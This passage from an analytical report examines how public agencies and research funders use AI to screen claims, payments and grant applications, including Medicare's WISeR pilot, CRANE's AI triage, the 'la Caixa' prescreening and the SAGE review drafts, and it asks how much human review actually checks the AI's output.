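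The developers also had to fit the system into a process that was already under way. An outside company ran the evaluation platform, which limited how far the developers could build the results into the reviewers' usual screens. Some reviewers did not trust the system and may have kept checking fields it had cleared. Marques and colleagues do not report how often reviewers opened a document behind a "No Verification Needed" label. If they often did, the human check was stronger than the label indicates, which would also help explain the modest saving.

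It is unclear how much of the 20.1% came from the system, because the developers compared the periods before and after it arrived, without a group of reviewers who carried on without it. Reviewers may have become faster because they had seen more claims. The later claims may have been easier, or management may have changed something else at the same time. The programme could have dealt with most of these problems by randomly assigning incoming claims to reviewers with and without the system for a few weeks.

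The size of the gain is also slightly unclear. The developers describe the same result as cutting the average evaluation time by more than 20%, which would bring the 60 minutes per claim down to 48 or less.

Marques and colleagues expect that fully automated evaluation could become viable as models improve, especially if agencies redesign the process around them. By the rough arithmetic above, removing the remaining field checks would save about three more minutes per claim, but it would also remove the last human check on those fields. Their other suggestions may bring greater gains. They propose enforcing stricter file formats, giving applicants clearer guidelines and checking files on submission. These changes would reduce the number of documents reviewers have to sort out by hand without weakening the check on payments.

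### Fewer appeals and divided reviewers

The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% before the system to 20.4% after it. Requests for clarification fell only slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per claim. Marques and colleagues take both changes as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes and became more consistent.

That may be right, since a reviewer with a clear list of discrepancies is less likely to refuse a claim because of a misread date. But the appeal rate would also fall if the system missed more errors, because homeowners do not appeal against overpayments. The developers could have separated these explanations by reporting the share of claims that reviewers refused, and how many appeals succeeded, before and after the change.

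Reviewers who had helped to develop the system were strongly positive about it. Among those who started using it later, many experienced reviewers found it very useful and estimated that it saved them up to 40% of their time. Others struggled to use it or lost confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes.

Those mistakes were mostly minor errors and false alerts. This is to be expected, because reviewers notice a false alert when they open the document but usually never find out about an error the system missed. Their trust in the system therefore depends mainly on how often it raises false alerts. If the developers reduced false alerts by making the comparison more lenient, reviewers would probably trust the system more even though it would miss more errors.

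Marques and colleagues recommend explaining the system's limits to sceptical reviewers and helping them become more tolerant of small errors. Explaining the limits is good advice, but an agency should be more careful about encouraging tolerance, because a sceptical reviewer who keeps opening invoices may be the only person who would notice a missed error. It would help to show reviewers how often the system had been wrong on fields it cleared, so that they could base their trust on its record rather than on their irritation.

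### Medicare's check on refusals

ReClaim sends reviewers to mismatches, whether the claim might be approved or refused. A large pilot in the United States requires a human check mainly on refusals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or have certain disabilities. In January 2026, CMS began the six-year pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators.

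A doctor in these states can request prior authorisation, a decision on coverage before the treatment. One private company in each state handles the requests with AI and its own clinicians. A doctor can also treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. It is unclear how much the companies rely on language models. An engineer at one of them told Think Global Health that the AI was not very different from the text-analysis software insurers had used for decades.

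CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) and its shorter CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* set out when a clinician has to look at a case.

| Outcome | Does CMS require a clinician's review first? |
|---|---|
| The company approves a request before treatment | No |
| The company refuses a request before treatment | Yes |
| The company dismisses a request, for example because the patient's Medicare number is missing | No review of medical need |
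| The company decides on a bill after treatment | Yes, whether it approves or refuses |
| Medicare denies a bill because the doctor sent no records within 45 days | No |

CMS's requirements mostly follow the rule that a person should check a case wherever it could otherwise end. A patient whom the company wrongly refuses may go without treatment, so a clinician has to confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. The gaps are in administrative outcomes. If software fails to recognise a valid Medicare number and dismisses the request, CMS does not require anyone to consider whether the patient needs the treatment. The doctor can submit a new request, but someone in the doctor's office has to notice the problem and prepare the request.

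WISeR protects less against mistaken approvals than a rule that sends some payments to a person. CMS audits the companies' decisions. It also lets companies exempt doctors who have made at least ten requests and had at least 90% approved. The company then asks an exempt doctor for records on no more than ten claims a year, and Medicare takes the money back if a treatment was not medically necessary. These checks can reveal a pattern of bad approvals, but they will miss most individual mistakes.

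The way CMS pays the companies is more controversial. A company earns money when it refuses a request and the refusal stands. CMS starts with the average amount that Medicare spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. It subtracts a discount for the share of claims that Medicare already refused before the pilot, pays the company 25% of the rest, and adjusts the payment for the quality of the company's work. If the average is $4,000 and the discount is 10%, the company earns about $900 for a refusal, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for an approval.

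The clinician who confirms a refusal works for, or with, the company that earns the $900. The clinician may be conscientious, but an agency that wanted an independent check would not normally choose a reviewer whose employer profits from one of the two answers.

CMS argues that its safeguards discourage bad refusals. The company gets no payment if a doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and succeeds, or if someone wins an appeal, and CMS can take back money it has already paid. The company earns at most one payment per patient and treatment, however many times it refuses, and must pay to handle every resubmission. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise.

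These rules discourage refusals that a doctor will contest, but they do much less to protect a patient whose doctor gives up. To appeal through Medicare's formal process after a refusal, a doctor first has to provide the treatment, submit the bill and have Medicare deny it. Many doctors will be unwilling to risk not being paid for an expensive procedure. CMS's own audits are therefore the main protection against wrong refusals that nobody contests.

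Published approval rates suggest that human review makes a difference. In Oklahoma, the head of Humata Health told Think Global Health that the company approves 88% of requests immediately. A doctor and a nurse review the other 12% and approve many of those. In Texas, according to a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, 62% of requests are approved at first and 84% after human review. If both Texas figures describe the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that the first stage had not, or 58%. Reviewers who simply accepted the software's result would have approved far fewer. However, some doctors may have supplied better paperwork between the two stages, and neither state's figures show how many of the remaining refusals were right.

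The pilot has also been slow for some patients. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), published by EFF, the records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit describe widespread delays, denials and reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials means little without the total number of requests, but CMS expects a decision within three days, so an 83-day wait is a serious failure by its own standard. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned.

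The best evidence on the pilot's effects comes from a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, which compared the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and other targeted treatments by about 20%, while untargeted treatments did not change significantly. This comparison is stronger than the one for ReClaim because it includes places without the new system. CMS had planned for such a comparison to some extent. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists "comparison feasibility" among the reasons for choosing the states.

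The study measures how many treatments people received. That number would fall if companies correctly refused wasteful treatments, but also if they refused necessary ones or if doctors stopped asking because the process was too much trouble. To tell these apart, CMS could have independent clinicians review random samples of refusals and approvals without knowing what the company decided.

### Proposed rules for Medicaid

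A similar choice arises in Medicaid, the US programme that covers people on low incomes. Under new rules, states will have to check whether many recipients are working, studying or volunteering, or qualify for an exemption. The Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid's *Use Case Best Practice Guide* proposes how to use AI for these checks. Insurers, health centres, technology companies and others agreed on its recommendations through several rounds of voting. The guide describes a design and contains no results from a working system.

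The guide would ban fully automated denials and removals from the programme. A trained caseworker would make the final decision before anyone lost coverage. The caseworker would have access to the underlying information and the authority to overrule the system, and would have to record the decision. This goes further than CMS's requirement for WISeR because it specifies what the reviewer must be able to see and do.

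The guide suggests sorting cases by the system's confidence that a person is eligible. At 95% or above, the case would get streamlined approval. Between 80% and 94%, a human reviewer would confirm the result. Below 80%, the agency would ask for more information. If wage records were missing or 60 days old, for example, the system would pause and send the case to a caseworker, and the person would keep their coverage in the meantime.

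Adding a category for unclear cases improves on a simple match or mismatch, but an agency should test the cut-offs before adopting them. A score of 95% is useful only if about 95% of the cases with that score turn out to be eligible. A change to the instructions could also raise the scores, as in Yorke's experiment, and suddenly move thousands of cases out of the human queue.

The lowest category has a different weakness, because a person who doesn't answer a request for information can lose their coverage. To reduce this risk, the guide recommends grace periods, reminders and help by phone or in person. It also warns that caseworkers will start to override alerts by reflex if every case generates one. ReClaim's developers reduced false alerts for a similar reason.

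### Federal reviews of audits and grant spending

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses AI after it has handed out the money. States, universities and charities that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must submit an annual audit. In May 2026, HHS announced that AI tools were analysing at least five years of these audits from all 50 states. The department said it could withhold payments, disallow costs or end grants if organisations did not fix the problems found.

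The announcement does not describe who checks the findings of the AI tools, which include ChatGPT. When a reporter asked about safeguards against mistakes, Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, replied that the department was evaluating public reports and not uncovering new information, according to Associated Press' *The Trump administration expands its use of AI* (2026). A model can misread a public report as easily as a private one, though a public report makes it easier for a state to prove that the AI made a mistake. A person should compare the finding with the audit before the department withholds any money. The department had released no official results when Mondaq's *HHS Expands Use of AI in Detection of Healthcare Fraud* appeared.

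The Health Resources and Services Administration, part of HHS, has been developing a tool that summarises audit findings and helps to write the letters that formally settle them. In its public inventory, HHS describes the tool, listed as the *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, as an aid for human auditors and rates it as affecting neither rights nor safety. The entry mentions an evaluation of the model's accuracy but gives no error rate, and it describes no step in which an auditor must compare a letter with the original audit. This rating seems too low, since the letters can determine whether an organisation has to repay money.

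In another case, HHS has disclosed more about who makes the decision. Two of its agencies used an AI tool to search grants and applications for concepts from the president's executive orders, such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Department leaders made the final decisions to change or end grants, according to *Grants Management*, released in December 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress. This shows who was responsible, but not whether those leaders read the applications or only the passages the tool had picked out.

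The department also plans to use AI to screen health claims before paying them. Representatives of doctors and hospitals have asked that a human review any AI-flagged denial before it becomes final. When The Next Web published *HHS launches AI initiative to detect fraud and waste*, the rules did not require such a review, and the department had not said how it would audit the models' errors.

The closest American counterpart to ReClaim is at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which sends out about $77 billion a year. Its acting finance chief, Irving Dennis, plans to use AI to collect and analyse the invoice or contract behind every payment that a grant recipient makes to a supplier. Dennis told senators that a pilot with ten recipients was a "great success" and later gave 30 September 2026 as the target launch date, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant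 spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026).

A week before that date, the tool was not in HUD's public inventory of AI systems, although a source at the department said staff were updating the list. Grant recipients therefore could not use it to find out who would review a flagged payment. Some experts worried that small organisations could not afford to contest the AI's mistakes. HUD could partly address this by having a person read the invoice and contract before asking a recipient to explain a payment. It would also need to check some of the payments the tool does not flag, because an invoice can match a payment exactly and still be for something the grant does not cover.

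## Screening grant applications before expert review

Grant applications have no invoices for a reviewer to check. In 2026, the network behind UKRI's cybersecurity call agreed to start again and review all the applications after AI screening had rejected half of them.

### The CRANE call

The network is the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment, or CRANE. Greenberg's *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency* reports that the University of Oxford leads it with £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's councils. On 15 June 2026, CRANE (2026) invited proposals for pilot projects. It had about £580,000 to award, in grants of up to £50,000. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE expected to tell applicants the outcome by 11 September.

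In the call document, CRANE wrote that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". Reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and an award panel would decide the final ranking. Applicants could reasonably have expected a person to read every proposal. CRANE did not explain what it would do with a proposal that an AI tool marked as weak.

On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported the rejections. Academics were dismayed, and some criticised UKRI for helping to fund the network. On 5 October, CRANE committed to reviewing all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

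CRANE could have kept every promise in its call while AI rejected half the proposals. Reviewers are accountable for the reviews they write, but no reviewer read the proposals that AI rejected. The panel could rank every proposal it received, but the wrongly rejected ones never reached it, so its routing share for those errors was zero, however skilled its members were.

Innovation and Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025) recommends AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. Advice based on stages can miss that a rejection at pre-screening is also a final funding decision, as it was for every proposal that CRANE's pre-screening tool rejected.

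The cost of expert review is an argument for what CRANE did. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might, in exceptional cases, accept AI decisions alone for small grants, where the experts' time would cost too much relative to the award. CRANE's smallest grants were £10,000, and a few hours of several professors' time would cost a noticeable fraction of that.

A person could have checked the rejections fairly quickly. CRANE limited proposals to 4,000 words for the largest grants and 1,500 for the smallest. If 100 teams had applied, and one person had spent 20 minutes on each of the 50 rejected proposals, the check would have taken about 17 hours. Redoing the whole review takes far longer. The projects were also due to start between October and December, so CRANE probably lost more time than the tool had saved.

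One of the research topics in CRANE's call was how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

### How closely model scores track the experts

How much a funder loses by trusting a model's ranking depends on how good that ranking is. The largest public test of such rankings, by Thelwall and colleagues, used 2,267 applications from four UKRI calls in 2023, two from EPSRC and two from the Economic and Social Research Council.

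To keep the applications confidential, UKRI made them available only in a secure computing environment without internet access. The researchers therefore had to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Of the small and mid-sized models they chose, Google's Gemma 3 27B did best. Its score for each proposal is the average of ten attempts.

| Whose scores | Compared with | Average rank correlation |
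|---|---|---|
| Gemma | The average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Gemma | One reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer | Another reviewer | 0.24 |
| Gemma | The average of the panel members | 0.17 |
| Gemma | One panel member | 0.14 |
| One panel member | Another panel member | 0.38 |

Gemma matches a single reviewer's score somewhat less well (0.19) than another human reviewer does (0.24). The table's higher figure for Gemma, 0.26, measures its match with the average of several reviewers, which is easier to match because it varies less than one person's score. That figure therefore doesn't show that Gemma does better than a human reviewer. The gap is much wider for panel members, who had already seen the reviewers' scores.

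Given two proposals, Gemma would choose the reviewers' preferred one 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% by chance.

The language model Gemma's scores are not much use except for ranking applications. In one EPSRC call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets were normally distributed, rejecting every application scored below 4 would remove about a third of them using the reviewers' scores, but only about 1% using Gemma's. A funder relying on Gemma's ranking would instead have to decide in advance what share to reject, and would reject that share even in a year when nearly all the applications were good.

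The test probably understates what a model can do, because Gemma was given only the sections on the project's vision and approach, while the experts also saw those on the team, costs, ethics and data.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports a similar test on 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are available under Sweden's public records law. The models' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.22 on average, and at 0.33 for the best model, Gemma 3 27B. On the 26 applications scored by two expert panels, the panels' scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few applications the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

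The models did about as well with only the title and summary as with the whole proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns rather than meaningfully evaluating the proposals. If so, a person who reads the methods of a rejected proposal is evaluating it in a way the model did not.

Agreeing with experts is not always desirable. In a well-known 1997 study of these Swedish applications, Wennerås and Wold found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. A model that reproduced those scores perfectly would have reproduced this disparity too.

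Stronger models may do better, but there is little evidence so far. The smallest Gemma model did much worse than the 27-billion-parameter version, which suggests that size helps. But two slightly larger models that reason before they answer did worse than Gemma in the UK test, and a DeepSeek model with about 70 billion parameters did no better than Gemma in the Swedish one. None of these models is as capable as the leading commercial ones. Thelwall and colleagues cite one study, by Ding and colleagues, of proposals to use physics equipment, in which correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across different years and tools. Those applications are specialised, and the range is too wide for a general research funder to know what to expect.

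### What a cut by model score would lose

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and discards the 50 with the lowest model scores. Discarding 50 at random would lose, on average, ten of the 20 proposals that reviewers would rate highest. If the model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, and both are normally distributed, discarding by model score would lose about seven of the 20, or 35%.

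Proposals in the top fifth of a normal distribution average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.26, their model scores average only 0.26 × 1.4 = 0.36 standard deviations above the model's mean. Individual scores vary around this value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.26²), or 0.97. The cut-off is at the model's mean, which is 0.36 ÷ 0.97 = 0.38 of these standard deviations lower. If the scores are normally distributed, about 35% of them fall below the cut-off.

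A smaller cut would lose fewer strong proposals but save the reviewers much less work. If the funder discarded only the 20 lowest-scoring proposals, it would lose about two of the reviewers' top 20, compared with four if it discarded the same number at random.

Reviewers are noisy too, so some proposals reach their top fifth by luck, and losing one of those may be no loss. One more human reviewer would not do much better than Gemma. If each proposal has three reviewers, and any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, a fourth reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other three. Discarding the lower half by the fourth reviewer's scores would lose about 31% of the top fifth. Gemma is slightly worse than a human reviewer on this measure, but far cheaper.

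This is a good argument for using a model as one reviewer among several, as Thelwall and colleagues also suggest. It is a weaker argument for letting a model reject half the applications, because few funders would let a single human reviewer do that.

Noise among reviewers also explains only part of the low correlation. A model that perfectly predicted what reviewers have in common would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of the same three reviewers, and a cut by its scores would lose about 10% of the top fifth. Gemma falls far short of that, so a better model could improve considerably on 35%.

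A model that marks down an unusual method can do so in every proposal it scores, whereas a reviewer who dislikes the method affects only the proposals sent to that reviewer. Using several models gives limited protection. In the Swedish test, the models correlated at 0.34 with each other and 0.22 with the experts, so some of what the models had in common did not reflect what the experts valued.

The normal distribution is a simplification, and counts from real competitions would be better. The project behind the UK study aims to simulate review processes that include model scores and examine the effects on equality and diversity, according to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* lists triage of weak proposals among the four roles for AI that the researchers plan to test.

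### A person between the flag and the rejection

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses AI at the same stage as CRANE did, but two people look at each proposal before the foundation removes it. Its biomedical programme in Spain and Portugal receives 500 to 700 applications a year and funds around 5 to 7% of them. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how the system works:

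1. Three models separately predict whether a proposal belongs in the bottom, middle or top class.
2. If all three choose the bottom class, the system flags the proposal for removal. Every other proposal goes to peer review as usual.
3. Two people who have served on the programme's earlier selection committees read the flagged proposal.
4. If either of them has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to peer review. Otherwise it is out.

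The foundation uses BERT models, a smaller and older kind than Gemma, to sort text into classes. It trained them on the full text of past proposals and their peer review scores, without personal information about the applicants. In 2023, the bottom class contained proposals that scored below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8.

The foundation first ran the system in 2022 alongside its normal selection process, without affecting any applicant. It began using the system in selection decisions in 2023. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the numbers for a later round.

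| Round | Applications | Flagged by the models | Sent to peer review anyway | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26% of those flagged) | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
| Later round | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

The reviewers overruled the models in a quarter to two-fifths of cases, so they were not simply accepting the models' judgments. But most of the proposals they rescued turned out to be weak. Of the 65 rescued in the first two rounds, only one reached the final interviews, and it did not win funding. Across the whole programme, about 80 proposals a year, or roughly 15%, reach the interviews. The models had therefore picked out a weak group, and the reviewers were being cautious, as the foundation had asked.

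The trial also shows that the two reviewers can miss a fundable proposal. Both agreed to remove one that the models had flagged, but it went on to win funding in the normal process. The project differed from what usually succeeds in the programme, and the peer reviewers were divided because some thought its impact would be too local.

The reviewers also looked at 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and they would have discarded one that later won funding. This mistake would not have mattered in the real system, which sends unflagged proposals straight to peer review, but it suggests that a quick read by two experienced people is a rather weak check on its own.

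Losing one winner is still a good result for the system as a whole. At a success rate of about 5%, around 27 of the 546 applicants would have won funding, so removing 86 applications at random would have eliminated about four winners. But this was a single trial, and one or two more errors would have made the result look much less impressive.

After the trial, the reviewers told the foundation that knowing a proposal was up for removal made it hard to approach it neutrally, and they discussed whether the foundation should withhold that information. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reply that reviewers would then have to review every proposal in full, defeating the purpose of a quick check. They would rather remind reviewers that wrongly removing a good proposal is a much worse mistake than sending a poor one to peer review. That is true, but the trial reviewers also knew about the set-up,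 and they still missed the one flagged proposal that mattered. The foundation might do better to ask reviewers to write a short opinion before they see the models' results.

It is less clear how much time the system saves. In 2023, two people each read 98 flagged proposals, for a total of 196 quick reads, and 63 proposals did not need a full review. According to Sandström and Thelwall, a full review involves three detailed expert reports, so the foundation avoided about 189 reports. The system saves much time only if a quick read takes much less time than a detailed report. Some reviewers doubted that the saving was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the initial screening. The foundation rejected this because about 30% of the proposals that reach peer review are still immature, and a lottery could fund some of them.

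Carbonell Cortés and colleagues are more worried about appeals. When they wrote, applicants could not contest a removal or resubmit the proposal with the reviewers' feedback. They argue that the foundation should allow both, since the human check is superficial and the reviewers have an incentive to agree with the models. Appeals would also let the foundation learn about its mistakes, because a removed proposal never gets a peer-review score.

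Removed proposals have no score, so mistaken removals could affect later screening. The foundation retrains the models every year and expects to include removed proposals among the examples of weak ones. If the system wrongly removes a proposal with an unusual method, next year's models may learn that proposals with that method are weak. The foundation could guard against this by sending a few removed proposals to full peer review before using them for training.

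Other funders may find the design hard to copy in full. The foundation's own innovation programme could not use the same approach because it had too few past applications and its criteria had varied too much. A new network such as CRANE, running the main call of its first phase, has even less data to train on. It would have to rely on a general language model without having measured the model's accuracy on CRANE applications. It could still copy the use of two human readers, which doesn't depend on training data.

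### Testing a model on past applications

UKRI has chosen to study AI screening before relying on it. It wants faster assessment mainly because of the volume of applications, which rose by 57% across 12 funders between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and late 2025, according to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least 50% by 2031. Salmon (2026) reports in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the organisation had "gulped" when he set this target.

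In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures to help it reach that goal, starting in October. Most do not involve AI. For example, UKRI will limit applications to some popular calls and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. Two of the measures directly concern triage.

UKRI will test having its own staff sort applications first, and they will be able to reject some without sending them to outside experts. People will therefore do a step that CRANE had given to a tool. The staff may not be experts in the subject and will be under pressure to get through many applications. In the "la Caixa" trial, the two experienced reviewers would have rejected two applications that later won funding, so UKRI should not assume that its staff will be right just because they are human. It could check their accuracy by asking them to sort some old applications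 without telling them which ones won funding.

UKRI also plans a retrospective trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. No applicant can lose a grant in such a trial, and UKRI could use it to test models much stronger than Gemma, provided it can keep the applications confidential.

The results will be most useful to a funder considering triage if UKRI reports not only a correlation but also how many of the funded proposals the model would have placed in the bottom 10%, 20% or 50%. UKRI should also ask experts to reread some of the funded proposals that the model ranked low, without telling them about the ranking, because the disagreement alone won't show whether the model or the original panel made a mistake.

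A trial on old applications has a weakness that better design cannot fix, because the applicants were writing for human experts. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants may start writing for AI if funders begin to use it. A model that did well on proposals from 2023 could do worse once consultants have worked out what it scores highly. UKRI would need to repeat the comparison after any live use begins.

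Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a smaller trial of this kind. The organisation, which funds research on social problems, receives more than 70 short proposals a year. Academics, practitioners and staff normally read them all and choose about 15 for closer review by subject experts.

The team built a system in which several AI agents (models that each handle one part of a task) wrote background reports on every proposal, including reviews of the relevant research. Another agent then compared the proposals two at a time and explained which was stronger. After more than a thousand comparisons, nearly 30 for each proposal, the system ranked the whole pool with a rating method from chess. Because the agent has to pick a winner each time, this method avoids the bunched-up scores that Gemma produced.

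Stanford Impact Labs tested AI rankings on more than 200 applications from four years of funding. The AI was about as good as the usual first-round reviewers at identifying the proposals that eventually won money. It ranked a full pool in two days for roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

This is encouraging, and the test was unfair to the AI in one way. Only proposals shortlisted by the human process could win funding, so the AI got no credit for spotting a good proposal that people had turned down. But the test could also have overstated the AI's ability. The winning projects had been running for up to several years, and agents that search for background research might have found their results or an announcement of the award. Stanford Impact Labs does not say in its account whether it blocked this.

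In its 2025–2026 funding round, the organisation ran its usual process and then showed the AI reports to key decision-makers before they had finished the shortlist. The reports included points the human reviewers had not flagged and influenced decisions on borderline proposals. They also helped staff find suitable experts for the next stage. The organisation suspects that the AI's choices may affect some fields or methods more than others, but it has not yet worked out whether that would be bias or better judgement.

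People at Stanford Impact Labs will continue to review every proposal, so someone will still read those the AI ranks poorly. This gives up much of the possible saving, but the organisation can manage it because it receives only about 70 short proposals a year. UKRI receives far more applications and probably can't do the same for every call. For its larger calls, the design at "la Caixa" is a more realistic starting point.

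### Screening the applicants themselves

Graham (2026), in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*, reports that the US Department of Transportation uses AI to look for links between potential adversaries and the people and organisations that apply for its research grants. A researcher could lose a grant because of a model's mistake, regardless of how good the proposal is.

Many of an applicant's foreign links, such as a post at a particular university, are matters of fact, unlike the quality of a proposal. An AI tool could confuse two researchers with the same name, but an official could often tell them apart by opening the original staff page or publication. Deciding whether a real link is a security risk takes more judgement. For example, two applicants may each have written a paper with the same foreign laboratory, one on earthquake-proof bridges and the other on drone navigation.

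An official should therefore check the evidence for a link before the department rejects an applicant, and the applicant should have a chance to explain it where security allows. Officials would also have to run full background checks on some of the applicants the tool cleared, to find links it missed.

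## Approving or verifying a drafted assessment

In some programmes, reviewers now receive applications with a draft assessment written by a model, which may include a summary, a proposed score or reasons for a score. Reviewers can change any of it, but the draft affects what they look for, and anything it leaves out is hard to notice.

Marques and colleagues publish a sample summary from IExp, the Portuguese programme for companies that want to sell abroad. They instructed GPT-4o to cover the company's reference clients and whether its sales depend on only a few of them. The sample, about the company that sells sunglasses, covers neither, though the researchers may have shortened it for publication. Even so, a reviewer who received this version would see paragraphs on competitors, markets and trade fairs, and no sign that the client information was missing. The reviewer would have to open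 the application to find out whether one shop bought most of the sunglasses.

A proposed score gives the reviewer a number to start from. A reviewer who would have given an application 3 out of 5 may see a 4, decide that 4 is defensible and leave it. Written reasons can have a stronger effect, because they supply an argument the reviewer would otherwise have to work out from the application.

An agency can easily measure how closely final assessments match the drafts, but a close match can mean either that the draft was accurate or that the reviewer didn't check it. If two of a draft's 20 statements are wrong, a reviewer who checks them all and corrects those two gets a 90% match, while one who signs without reading gets 100%.

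### Near-identical summaries in Portugal

IExp had €32 million for small and medium-sized companies. GPT-4o helps its reviewers with six tasks, including summarising the application, sorting the company's planned activities, looking for inconsistencies and proposing a score with a justification. For each task, the model receives only the sections that the evaluation team considers relevant, so a summary will miss any important fact that the company put in another section.

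Marques and colleagues compared the model's summaries with the reviewers' summaries, first for 50 applications from past calls, which people had reviewed without the tool, and then for 11 applications from the latest call, whose reviewers had the tool. Their main measure was cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with a score of 1 being the closest possible match. The average score was 0.77 for the past applications and 0.99 for the latest ones.

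The researchers conclude that the tool now "helps reviewers standardize evaluations" and lets them work faster and concentrate on key details. This claim has some merit, because the model always writes five paragraphs on set topics, and an official comparing 40 companies would find that format easier to use than 40 summaries in different styles. The developers may also have improved their instructions between the two tests, which would have raised the similarity even if no reviewer had seen a draft.

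But neither explanation fits the other reported measures. ROUGE-L, BLEU and METEOR mostly count shared words and phrases, and all three rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9. Two people who follow the same template and agree about a company will still choose different words. The reviewers almost certainly kept the model's text with very few changes.

Leaving the drafts alone doesn't prove the reviewers were careless. They may have checked every sentence against the application and found nothing wrong, or they may never have opened the application. Marques and colleagues also infer that the reviewers liked the standardised summaries, although nobody said so explicitly. The reviewers may equally have kept drafts they thought mediocre because rewriting them would have taken an afternoon.

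The programme could use its next 40 applications to distinguish standardisation from copying. Two reviewers would summarise each application using the same five-paragraph template, with a coin toss deciding which of them got the model's draft. A third person, who didn't know which reviewer had the draft, would check both summaries and the unedited draft against the application and count the wrong and missing facts. If the tool improves the work, the assisted summaries should contain fewer mistakes than the unassisted ones, and reviewers should have corrected most of the mistakes in the draft. If reviewers are copying, the draft's mistakes will remain in the assisted summaries. The share of the draft's mistakes that reviewers corrected is the detection rate, d, which can't be calculated from similarity scores.

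For one of the six tasks, deciding whether an activity counts as marketing or organisational innovation, the programme already has a baseline that no draft has influenced. On 764 past applications, GPT-4o's labels matched the reviewers' about 70% of the time and matched the companies' own labels more often. If the match with reviewers rose to 95% in the next call, the most likely explanation would be that reviewers had started to accept labels they used to change. In many of those cases, the result would move closer to what the applicant had written.

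### Higher agreement after reviewers saw the drafts

A system called SAGE raises the same problem with scores. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how it drafts reviews of applications from nonprofit organisations:

1. Software collects the parts of the form and the attachments that are relevant to each of the funder's criteria.
2. A language model works through a checklist that divides eight criteria into 37 subcriteria and 228 specific points, such as whether the applicant justifies the cost per participant. It records the evidence for each judgement and marks evidence that is missing.
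3. The software combines these records into a score and a comment for each criterion.
4. An expert reads the result and can dispute a statement, correct the evidence or change the score.

The researchers tested SAGE on the same 35 applications in two rounds. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. Kappa is 0 when two sets of scores agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

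| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the human scores | Three experts per application, in the original competition | The foundation's reviewers, after reading SAGE's drafts |
| What each comparison covers | The weighted score for a whole application | The score for one criterion |
| Number of comparisons | 105 | 202 |
| Agreement with SAGE | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The figures 0.29 and 0.58 are not directly comparable, because one measures agreement on scores for whole applications and the other on scores for single criteria. Varapaev and colleagues also report first-round agreement for each criterion, which allows a closer comparison. Agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.49 on the budget, from 0.34 to 0.67 on whether the project has clear results, and from 0.02 to 0.55 on the organisation's capacity. It rose at least slightly on all eight criteria, so the change of unit cannot explain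 the whole rise.

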